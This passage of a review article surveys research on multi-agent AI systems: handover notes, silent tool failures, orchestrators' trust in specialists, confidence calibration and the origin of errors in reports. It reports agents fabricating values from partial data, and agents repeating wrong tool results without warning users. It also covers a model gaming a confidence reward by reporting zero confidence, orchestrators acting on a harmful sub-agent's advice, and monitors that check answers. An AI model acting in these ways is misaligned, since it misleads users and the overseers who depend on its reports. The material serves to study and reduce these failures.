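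Other losses happen because the writer doesn't yet know what matters. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Eight agents each played one round and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. The rules of every game fit in a note of that length. The figures below are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores in rounds five to eight, on the ten games where it lost most from handing over:

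| What the player had | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| The same, with the writer told to revise the previous note | 1.98 |
| The same, with the writer told to list what was confirmed, ruled out and open | 1.57 |
| A note of the same length by a writer who could read the record of every round | 3.47 |
| The full record and no note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all the earlier rounds | 4.24 |

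A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every round, so changing agents did not lower the score. Replacing the record with a single summary lowered it by 0.82 points, and basing each note on the previous note lowered it by another 1.82. Changing the writer's instructions recovered at most 0.33 points. A writer who has seen only one round can't write down a rule that takes several rounds to work out.

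The loss was smaller across the full set of 56 games, which included easier ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.77 with notes and 4.41 as one continuous agent, and the stronger GPT-6 Astra scored 4.12 and 4.57. Liu found almost no loss on games that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two rounds. This loss is therefore unlikely with a simple lookup request but possible with a long investigation.

Forking avoids the problem by starting the specialist with a copy of the orchestrator's whole conversation. LangChain's *Agent Architecture* describes a mode for this. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), specialists that resumed with their earlier context succeeded more often than new ones that had only the orchestrator's advice. But the orchestrator tended to resume the specialists closest to a proof, so the context may not explain the whole difference.

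A full copy also passes on the orchestrator's mistakes. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, gave small Qwen3 models tasks they could solve from the evidence provided. Some runs also included the correct conclusion from earlier work and 32 copies of an outdated one. Compared with starting fresh, this lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 19 points but raised that of the 4-billion and 8-billion models by 15 and 13 points. The larger models could compare the two conclusions, but when only the outdated one was present, they usually followed it.

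Averaged over four model sizes, accuracy was 71.5% with a fresh start, 73.7% with everything passed on, and 94.8% with only the correct conclusion passed on. The last figure is an upper limit because Hu and Ramachandran already knew which conclusion was out of date, while an orchestrator has to determine this.

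## Do agents notice when a tool returns a wrong result?

Even a well-worded request can bring back a bad result. In the Lisbon example, the exchange-rate service might time out and return an error message, which an agent can notice by reading it. The service might instead return last year's rate in the usual format. This would be a silent failure, which an agent can notice only by comparing the rate with something else it knows. Or the service might return the right rate, $1.16 to the euro, and the orchestrator might make the mistake itself by dividing instead of multiplying.

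Web services sometimes return the standard code for success, "200 OK", with text such as "Service under maintenance". Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* that agents often take that text as the answer. They added a model call to review each response for such problems, which nearly doubled one measure of success on database queries.

Most research on this question tests single agents that call tools themselves. It shows how well a model judges a result, but not whether splitting the work improves or worsens that judgement. An orchestrator can be less able to notice a wrong result, because it may not see even an explicit error if a specialist fails to report it, as happened with the blocked page visits.

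### From a broken calculator to longer tasks

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early test of silent errors, gave five models a calculator that returned wrong answers to simple sums. The models tended to copy the wrong answer, sometimes with an invented justification, and could do much worse than with no calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped. With step-by-step reasoning, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

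Those models are long out of date, and they had only one output to judge. Later studies put silent errors inside longer tasks and measured separately whether the agent noticed the error, whether it changed its plan, and whether it still reached the goal.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks in simulated services such as file systems, travel booking and share trading. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. A program inserted one of four faults at a chosen step:

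- The call timed out.
- The tool was no longer available.
- The tool rejected the call because one of its inputs had a new name.
- The call succeeded, but the program changed the result and kept its format, for example by moving a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

Only the first three faults produced an error message. Each fault occurred once and later calls worked normally, except that a missing tool stayed missing. Other trials had no fault. Another model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

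| Result the agent received | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88% to 94% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 46% to 71% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 18% to 37% |

The three explicit errors all had rates between 91% and 92%, although they require different responses. The rate depended on whether there was an error message.

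The last row shows that agents sometimes report a problem when nothing is wrong. In the second row, they reported a problem in nearly six in ten trials with a silent error, but they would have raised some of those alarms anyway. If false alarms are equally common whether or not the value is wrong, the agents noticed only about 44% of the wrong values (the 32-point difference between the two rows divided by the 73.2% of trials without a false alarm).

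In these rates, an agent that spotted an error but didn't mention it in writing counts as having missed it. The judging model's verdicts matched a human reader's on 86% of the 92 trials that both assessed.

### Does more reasoning help?

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with the ordinary model from the same family, on the same tasks and faults. The reasoning models noticed the faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. The two kinds of model reached the correct outcome about equally often. The drop in noticing was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, and for DeepSeek it was small enough to be due to chance.

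This comparison covers only three pairs of models, so it is weak evidence about reasoning in general. The measure may also understate how well reasoning models perform if they sometimes find and correct an error without mentioning it.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered web search results, sub-agents' summaries and the output of a code-running tool. In contrast to the results above, the reasoning version of Qwen3 used plausible wrong results less often than the non-reasoning version, with all three tools and in both model sizes tested.

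Their study also shows that an agent can doubt a tool's number, find the right one and still report the tool's. In runs where the two Qwen3 reasoning models gave the code tool's wrong number as their answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and contained the correct number 73% and 64% of the time. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a wrong result from search or the code tool included a warning to the user.

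### Does it help to ask the agent to check?

Kraishan instructed the two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. This made no difference, as they treated silent errors as problems in 59.6% of trials with the instruction and 60.6% without it. The warning in the calculator study may have worked better because the model had nothing else to do, whereas these agents had to notice the error while carrying out a plan.

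A more specific instruction may help a little. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. The models then used the code tool's wrong results 30.4% of the time, down from 40.2%, and wrong search results 70.0% of the time, down from 75.4%. Their accuracy with correct results stayed the same.

### Recovery and ordinary variation between runs

Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of the simulated services, such as the files and bookings, with the state after a fault-free run by the same model. But two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so 63.3% is the baseline for the recovery rates.

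| Condition | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed input | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. About 40% of runs with silent errors differed, but nearly as many differed with no fault at all, so silent errors can't have caused all of those differences.

Silent errors may still do more harm than these figures suggest. If an agent reads a wrong hotel price and repeats it to the user, no booking changes, so the trial counts as a recovery. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports a similar problem with measuring only task success. Wrong values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed.

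### Confident answers from incomplete data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built 30 tasks using real files, databases and a local web server, and caused nine kinds of fault, including denied permissions, locked databases and results with some of the data missing. They sorted the agents' answers from 2,100 runs with faults into three groups: correct answers, including those reached through a valid workaround; honest failures, which reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result; and fabrications, which stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

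| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. Success rates alone would not show this difference.

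"Fabrication" here includes cases where the agent didn't make anything up. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly but reported the result, $32,000, as the total for all the rows, when the true total was $48,750.

Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with missing data of this kind, more than with any other fault. The rate is probably higher when data is really lost, because the fault didn't change the result in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

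To test whether the content of a tool's result affected how often agents fabricated, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the faulty call the same and varied only the result. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

Instructions had the same limits as in Kraishan's study. Telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it didn't help when part of the data was missing. An agent can't report that data is missing if it hasn't noticed. Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6%, further evidence that reasoning helps.

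### A second model that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. After an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can send advice. Before the agent submits its answer, a program checks whether the answer's main values appear in any tool output, and recalculates totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. The monitor's model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If the answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once.

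With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of this gain may come from a stronger model's advice rather than from the checks. Correct answers rose most for the two Llama models, by about 20 points each, and fell by 5.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The program checks values because the model was bad at it. An early version asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

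The monitor helped much less when data was missing, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs it never acted, because there was no error to trigger it. Recalculating the total doesn't help either, since $32,000 is the right total for the rows the agent received. The program would need outside information, such as how many rows to expect, to catch the mistake.

Automatic checks can also miss faults in text. The detector in *Outcome Monitors* caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 that altered plausible text.

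### Does checking change the answer?

An agent can check a suspicious result and still give the wrong answer. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) separates checking from answering correctly, using questions about small tables. In one example, an agent has to name the store with the highest revenue. The tool returns the right amount, $450,000, but names the wrong store. The original table is unchanged, so the agent could find the mistake by looking at the rows.

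On 118 tasks, corrupted tool results lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software framework that ran the agent. On 34 numerical tasks across three frameworks, GPT-5.4-mini accepted the wrong result without checking it or raising a doubt in 52% to 79% of affected runs, compared with 24% to 68% for Qwen3.6-35B and 17% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Tao and Yin then tested several ways of using a second attempt, with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks:

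| Method | Success with a corrupted result |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| A second attempt from scratch, using its answer | 100% |
| A second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% |
| The same, with a checklist of things to look for | 97% |

Starting again worked at least as well as being told to check. But this test corrupted only the first relevant result, so a second attempt could get correct data whether or not the agent was looking for errors. The automatic scoring may also explain the third method's low score. On a separate set of 20 tasks, the scoring program gave that method 80%, but human raters gave it 100%, the same as starting again.

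In a smaller experiment on 24 tasks with public data, Tao and Yin controlled the evidence given to the second attempt and found that success depended heavily on it. With correct data, all 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews reached the right answer. When the relevant data was corrupted again, no fresh attempt or review did.

In a further 1,572 runs, later results could also be corrupted. Agents checked and still gave the wrong answer in 101 of these runs. In 78 of them, every relevant check had returned corrupted data. The other 23 each included at least one unaltered check, but a program could find the correct answer in the output in only one of them. There is therefore little sign that agents saw the right answer and rejected it.

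### Silent failures in real scientific tools

In all these experiments, researchers introduced the faults. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) looked for silent failures that already existed in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific databases.

Language models compared the tools' documentation, websites and code to suggest possible failures. An agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite then tried questions designed to reveal them. Two authors reviewed 198 test cases for 15 tools by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

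Of these, 52 arose in the API, the interface that a database offers to other programs, and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent. The website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows how likely each peptide is to be active against microbes, but its API omits this. For ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, the API returns a field showing which submissions count toward a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops it. An agent can't recover these details from the response, even if it reads every word.

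The agent usually told the user about explicit errors, such as an unavailable service, but often didn't mention that a result might be incomplete. For instance, if an API returned the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, the agent might call them "the records".

The audit shows that silent failures occur in real tools. The researchers tested cases where they already suspected a problem, so 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

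Some evidence also shows how agents respond to errors that nobody planted. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to analyse images. In 309 cases, the agent's answer was right before the call and the tool's output was wrong. The agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 cases (13.9%). This is only a rough estimate, because a model judged which outputs were wrong, and two rounds of judging disagreed on at least one judgement in 35% of cases.

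### Misreading a correct result

There is less evidence about agents that receive a correct result and misread it. Singh and colleagues found only five misinterpretations. In one, the agent mistook a measure of statistical significance for a general confidence score.

The most direct test is *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025), which asked 15 models 1,298 questions about long responses from web services, including hotel-booking sites. The responses were correct and contained all the information the models needed, but the highest accuracy was only about 77%. Some errors were only differences in format, but accuracy stayed well below 90% even with lenient scoring. Most models were less accurate when the responses were longer. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well out of date, so current models probably make fewer of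 these mistakes.

Models often did better when they wrote a short program to extract the answer from a tool's response than when they read the response themselves. This is a small example of splitting the work, and when GPT-4o switched to it, 18% of its answers went from wrong to right and 9% went from right to wrong. The gains came from questions that required filtering or combining records. On questions that required combining records, 40% of answers improved and 2% got worse, while on questions that only required looking up one value, 1% improved and 14% got worse.

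An agent can also ignore a correct result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool. Seventeen of the models called the tool and then ignored its result in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks. The rate was 11% for Llama-3.1-70B and 30% for Llama-3.1-8B. Each task needed only a short, simple exchange, so the rates could be higher in long tasks.

Soni chose tool results that contradicted what the models were likely to remember, and counted following the tool as correct. The same behaviour would count as a mistake in the studies with corrupted tools. Making agents more suspicious can therefore cause them to reject good results. When Yang and colleagues told models to compare search results with what they already knew, the models used wrong results 67.6% of the time instead of 75.4%, but their accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%.

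## Does the orchestrator trust its specialists too much?

An orchestrator should trust a specialist according to how often that specialist is right on similar cases. In the Lisbon example, the travel model might be reliable on room prices but not on local taxes. The orchestrator should then accept its prices but verify its tax information.

Trust can be wrong in either direction. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for people who take advice from AI, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out:

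- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Too little trust lowers relative AI reliance, and too much lowers relative self-reliance. The same measures work for an orchestrator that takes advice from specialists.

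### A worked example

Suppose an orchestrator working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right. It can consult a specialist that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 60% of the time. If the orchestrator and the specialist make mistakes independently, the 100 cases divide like this:

| | 90% specialist | 60% specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 42 |
| Only the specialist right | 27 | 18 |
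| Only the orchestrator right | 7 | 28 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 12 |

If the orchestrator always defers to the specialist that is 90% accurate, it removes 27 errors and adds 7, so its accuracy rises to 90%. Always deferring to the 60% accurate specialist lowers its accuracy to 60%, because it removes 18 errors but adds 28.

The specialist that is right 60% of the time can still be useful if the orchestrator can tell which questions it answers well. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 50 are about prices, where this specialist is right 90% of the time, and 50 are about taxes, where it is right 30% of the time. The orchestrator alone is right 70% of the time on both. If it defers only on prices, it gets 45 price questions and 35 tax questions right, or 80% overall.

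The orchestrator might also judge each case separately. Its judgement matters only when exactly one of the two is right:

| How the orchestrator decides | Accuracy with 90% specialist | Accuracy with 60% specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 70% | 70% |
| Always defers | 90% | 60% |
| Picks the right side four times in five | 90.2% | 78.8% |
| Always picks the right side | 97% | 88% |

With the 90% specialist, an orchestrator with fairly good judgement does almost no better than one that always defers. If it picked the right side less than about 79% of the time, it would do better to defer every time.

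### Giving up a correct answer

Yang and colleagues, who altered the results of three kinds of tool, also measured how often a wrong result replaced an answer that the model got right without the tool. Across 14 models, this override rate averaged 56.4% for web search, 33.5% for a code-running tool and 26.8% for a sub-agent's summaries. Stronger models had lower rates, but in a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still had rates between 33% and 40%.

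A model can have a high override rate without trusting its tools too much. An orchestrator that always defers to the 90% specialist has an override rate of 100%, but it makes far fewer mistakes than it would alone. Deferring is a problem when the model has good reason to doubt the result, or when it doesn't adjust its trust in response to evidence about the tool's reliability.

Two other tests by Yang and colleagues address this more directly. In one, the six models that had used the code tool's wrong numbers 40.2% of the time used the same numbers only 1.8% of the time when they came from the user. The models could often do the arithmetic themselves, but they were much less likely to rely on their own answer when the wrong number came from a tool. The two conditions also differed in which tools were available, so the source of the number may not explain the whole gap.

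In the other test, the researchers labelled search results as high or low reliability and told the models to consider the labels. The models used wrong results 74.9% of the time when the label was "high" and 70.3% when it was "low". Models that trusted the results appropriately would probably have used the ones labelled "low" much less often.

### Confidence after a search and after running code

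An orchestrator that can't check an answer may rely on the specialist's stated confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that tools can change this confidence even when the answer is still wrong.

They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, in three ways: without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, had taught it to use the tool. The tool was web search for factual questions and a code interpreter for maths. They then compared the model's average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three settings:

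| Test | Tool | No tool | Told to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. They didn't test this explanation.

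The model was still overconfident with code, since it gave these wrong answers 87% to 89% confidence after training. The measure also leaves out right answers. Search training raised the model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%, so its higher confidence was partly justified, but not on the questions it still got wrong.

Xuan and colleagues then trained models to state their confidence more accurately. If q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, the reward was

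1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] for a right answer, and −β₂q² for a wrong one,

where β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. A right answer earns more if the model is confident, and a wrong answer costs more. Every right answer also earns at least 1, while no wrong answer earns more than 0.

Without that gap, the reward was zero for any answer stated with zero confidence, whether right or wrong. Under this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model became much better calibrated on Natural Questions, but its accuracy fell to 22.3%. It could avoid a penalty by giving a wrong answer and reporting no confidence in it.

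To measure calibration across all answers, the researchers used expected calibration error. This sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions not used in training, the new reward had these effects compared with ordinary search training:

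| Model | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.610 | 0.192 | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.441 | 0.150 | 40.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.287 | 0.106 | 42.2% | 41.8% |

The training also helped a model that used code, but its calibration error on the difficult AIME 2024 problems fell only from 0.692 to 0.573. All the models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

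### Trusting a name

Orchestrators can also respond to information that has little to do with whether an answer is right. Some favour their own vendor's models when they delegate. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether such preferences also affect which sub-agent's advice the orchestrator acts on.

The researchers gave eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K3, 1,890 tasks with four sub-agents each. One sub-agent had instructions that could lead to harm, and the other three worked for the user. The orchestrator saw a label for each sub-agent, such as its model name or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. In some tasks the labels were false.

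The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on the orchestrator's final action, which the risky response determined in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. In the paper's examples, the models behind the labels changed along with the labels, so the labels may not account for all of the difference.

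When the orchestrators consulted all four sub-agents and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrators still acted on the risky response 72.0% of the time, on average.

In many other tasks, the orchestrator had no contradiction to overlook. Even with all four sub-agents consulted, 48.8% of tasks produced no evidence against any of the responses, so consulting more sub-agents doesn't guarantee a warning.

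Mao and colleagues hid the labels from one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in three software environments. This improved 20 of 24 measures, but harmful outcomes became less severe in only one environment. Proving that the labels were genuine confirmed which model gave the advice, but not whether the advice was good, and it made harmful outcomes worse in all three environments.

### When the specialists agree on a wrong answer

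Sometimes the orchestrator cannot judge a specialist's answer. In *Agentic AI with Orchestrator-Agent Trust*, Roumeliotis, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) built a system that identifies apple leaf diseases from photographs. Two specialists, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-VL, each received the photograph and returned a diagnosis, a confidence score and an explanation. The orchestrator, o3-mini, received these responses but not the photograph. All three models are now well out of date.

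The researchers tested the system on 160 photographs in three versions:

| Version | Qwen-2.5-VL | GPT-4o | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 45.0% | 56.9% | 48.1% |
| Specialists trained on leaf photographs | 95.6% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| No special training, but with similar labelled photographs and a record of each specialist's reliability | 73.1% | 87.5% | 85.6% |

The orchestrator did worse than GPT-4o in every version. In the first version, Qwen-2.5-VL's average reported confidence was 94.3% and GPT-4o's was 87.4%, but GPT-4o was right more often. An orchestrator that followed the more confident specialist would often have followed the less accurate one.

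If the specialists disagree, the orchestrator can detect that one of them is wrong. If they confidently agree on the wrong disease, nothing in its input indicates a problem. Roumeliotis and colleagues found that these shared errors limited the trained system, and they still caused failures in the third version. Making the orchestrator rely less on the specialists couldn't have fixed these errors by itself, because it would have had equally strong grounds for rejecting their answers in the many cases where both were right.

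The third version raised the orchestrator's accuracy from 48.1% to 85.6%. The researchers credit the combination of better-judged trust and the retrieved photographs. Much of the gain probably came from the photographs, since GPT-4o's accuracy also rose, by 31 points. The orchestrator's final answer differed from GPT-4o's on 36 photographs. These departures corrected 16 of GPT-4o's errors and, judging from the accuracy figures, added 19 new ones. The orchestrator differed from Qwen-2.5-VL on only 22 photographs, even though it had a record showing that GPT-4o was more reliable.

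### Ignoring a specialist that is right

Orchestrators trust their specialists too little when they reject correct search results or request them again, though outright rejection was rare. Models that solve maths problems with code seem to make this mistake more often. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined the wrong answers of four open models on four sets of problems. For every model on every set, in at least 15% of the errors the code gave the right result but the model ignored it.

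They then added a rule based on the probabilities the model had assigned to each piece of its code while writing it. If these were high enough, the system prompted the model to accept the result, and otherwise to use the result to rethink its work. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. This gain is stronger evidence of misplaced distrust than the 15% figure, because it reflects any harm from accepting wrong results as well as the benefit of accepting right ones.

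Models can also give an expert too little weight. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. On five academic tests, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. Telling the teams which member was the expert didn't close the gap, because they tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views. This tendency to compromise also limited the damage when one member tried to sabotage the team. These teams had no orchestrator, so a system with an orchestrator that can choose the expert's answer might do better.

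### Do specialists do harm when they depart from the plan?

A specialist can also trust the orchestrator too little. In *OptAgent*, Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026) studied a system that manages buildings' energy use with 11 specialists and 72 tools. An orchestrator wrote a detailed plan, including which tools to call, and the specialists carried it out. The models were GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, all much weaker than current ones.

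In 2,650 cases, the specialists followed the plan 82.7% of the time. Average accuracy was 52.5% when they followed it and 26.2% lower when they didn't. Jiang and colleagues conclude that specialists' own reasoning generally hurts accuracy.

Another possibility is that specialists departed from the plan mainly in harder cases, which would have gone badly anyway. Comparing types of task gives little support for this, since specialists followed the plan about as often in tasks that needed one specialist (82.6%) as in tasks that needed several (83.1%). But difficulty can also vary within each type. Some plans may also have been bad, and a case with a bad plan could score poorly whether or not the specialist followed it. Specialists more capable than the orchestrator departed from its plans more often, perhaps because they noticed more faults in them.

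The scoring also makes some departures look harmful by definition. The tool score is the share of expected tools that the specialist called:

tool score = (expected tools called) / (expected tools).

Suppose the reference lists three tools and a specialist gets the right result with two of them. Its tool score is 67%, although nothing went wrong for the user. This score can never rise when a specialist drops a tool or fall when it adds one. Dropped tools made up 59.0% of all departures from the reference and came with the largest fall in accuracy, 39.1%. Added tools made no significant difference.

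When specialists kept the planned tools but changed their inputs, accuracy was 9.9% higher than when they followed the plan exactly. This suggests that some of the changes corrected the orchestrator's mistakes, although the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). A fairer test would run each plan with and without letting the specialist change it, then compare the final results instead of the tools used.

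### Trust when the odds are known

Whether to check a specialist's work also depends on the resources a check uses and the harm a mistake would do. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4 plans how a robot should stack blocks and also checks the plans. For every 100 plans, the checks prevent seven invalid ones but reject one valid one. They are worthwhile only if the benefit of avoiding seven failures outweighs the resources used for 100 checks and the loss of one valid plan.

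*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on decisions of this kind. In 324 simulated scenarios, a model made three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on it, test it, help it or take over. The instructions stated the costs and the rules for how often the partner succeeded, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

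GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%, and they often ran unnecessary tests. In 32 scenarios where testing first wasn't worth the cost, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one of these, every model except GPT-5.6 Sol ran a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the opposite mistake, skipping 8 of 42 worthwhile tests.

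Giving the models the exact probabilities didn't reliably help. When Chu and Huang supplied the correct odds after each piece of evidence, GPT-6 Luna fixed four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku fixed six of its eight but made five new ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect result also didn't carry over to Mao and colleagues' tasks. In about half of cases there, it acted on a risky response that another sub-agent had contradicted. The tests differ in many ways, but Chu and Huang's scenarios gave the model the rules it needed to work out how reliable its partner was. In Mao and colleagues' tasks, as in most real ones, the orchestrator had to judge reliability from labels and the responses.

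## Where do the errors in the final answer come from?

The part of a system that makes the most mistakes doesn't necessarily cause the most wrong answers. Suppose the travel model in the Lisbon example returns 100 facts, 30 of them wrong, and the orchestrator uses 20 in its replies. The orchestrator avoids most of the doubtful facts, so only 2 of the 20 are already wrong, but it garbles 4 others. The travel model's error rate is 30% and the orchestrator's is 20%, yet the orchestrator causes 4 of the 6 errors that reach the user.

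*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities in three systems that search the web and write long reports with citations: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these were the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a test of such reports. In each system, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes, and an orchestrator produces the report. In MS-Agent, a reporter drafts the chapters before the orchestrator edits them.

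### Two ways of counting errors

To find how often each part makes mistakes, Hirsch and colleagues compared its sentences with the material it had received. They used GPT-5 mini to look for four faults, in this order:

- Hallucination: the part's inputs don't fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input: the inputs support the sentence, but only with the help of material that had no citation.
- No citation: the inputs had citations, but the sentence has none.
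- Insufficient citations: the sentence leaves out a source it needs.

A hallucination in this sense can still be true, since the model may add a correct fact that its inputs don't mention. A part that accurately repeats an earlier part's mistake does not count as hallucinating.

To find where errors in the final report began, the researchers traced each sentence that its citations didn't support back through the system. They first tested the part of the system that wrote the report. If it had made a mistake, they attributed the error to it and stopped. Otherwise, they tested the part that had supplied the supporting text, and kept working backwards until they found a mistake or reached the original web page.

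| System and part | Model | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q search summaries | Outside search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
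| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |

In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator but caused less than a fifth as many errors in the final answer. The models named here date from 2025, and newer ones now perform better.

Parts with a narrow job made mistakes much less often. AI-Q's search summaries combine several web pages, and 62.0% of their sentences had a mistake. Summaries of a single page had mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit, though these systems also used different models.

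In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the two systems with stronger models, most final errors were citation faults. For example, MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited internal notes that a reader can't open. Hallucinations made up about 31% of final errors in AI-Q and 11% in MS-Agent, but 95% in TrajectoryKit, where the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that TrajectoryKit's weaker model explains the difference, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

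### Why the last writer gets most of the blame

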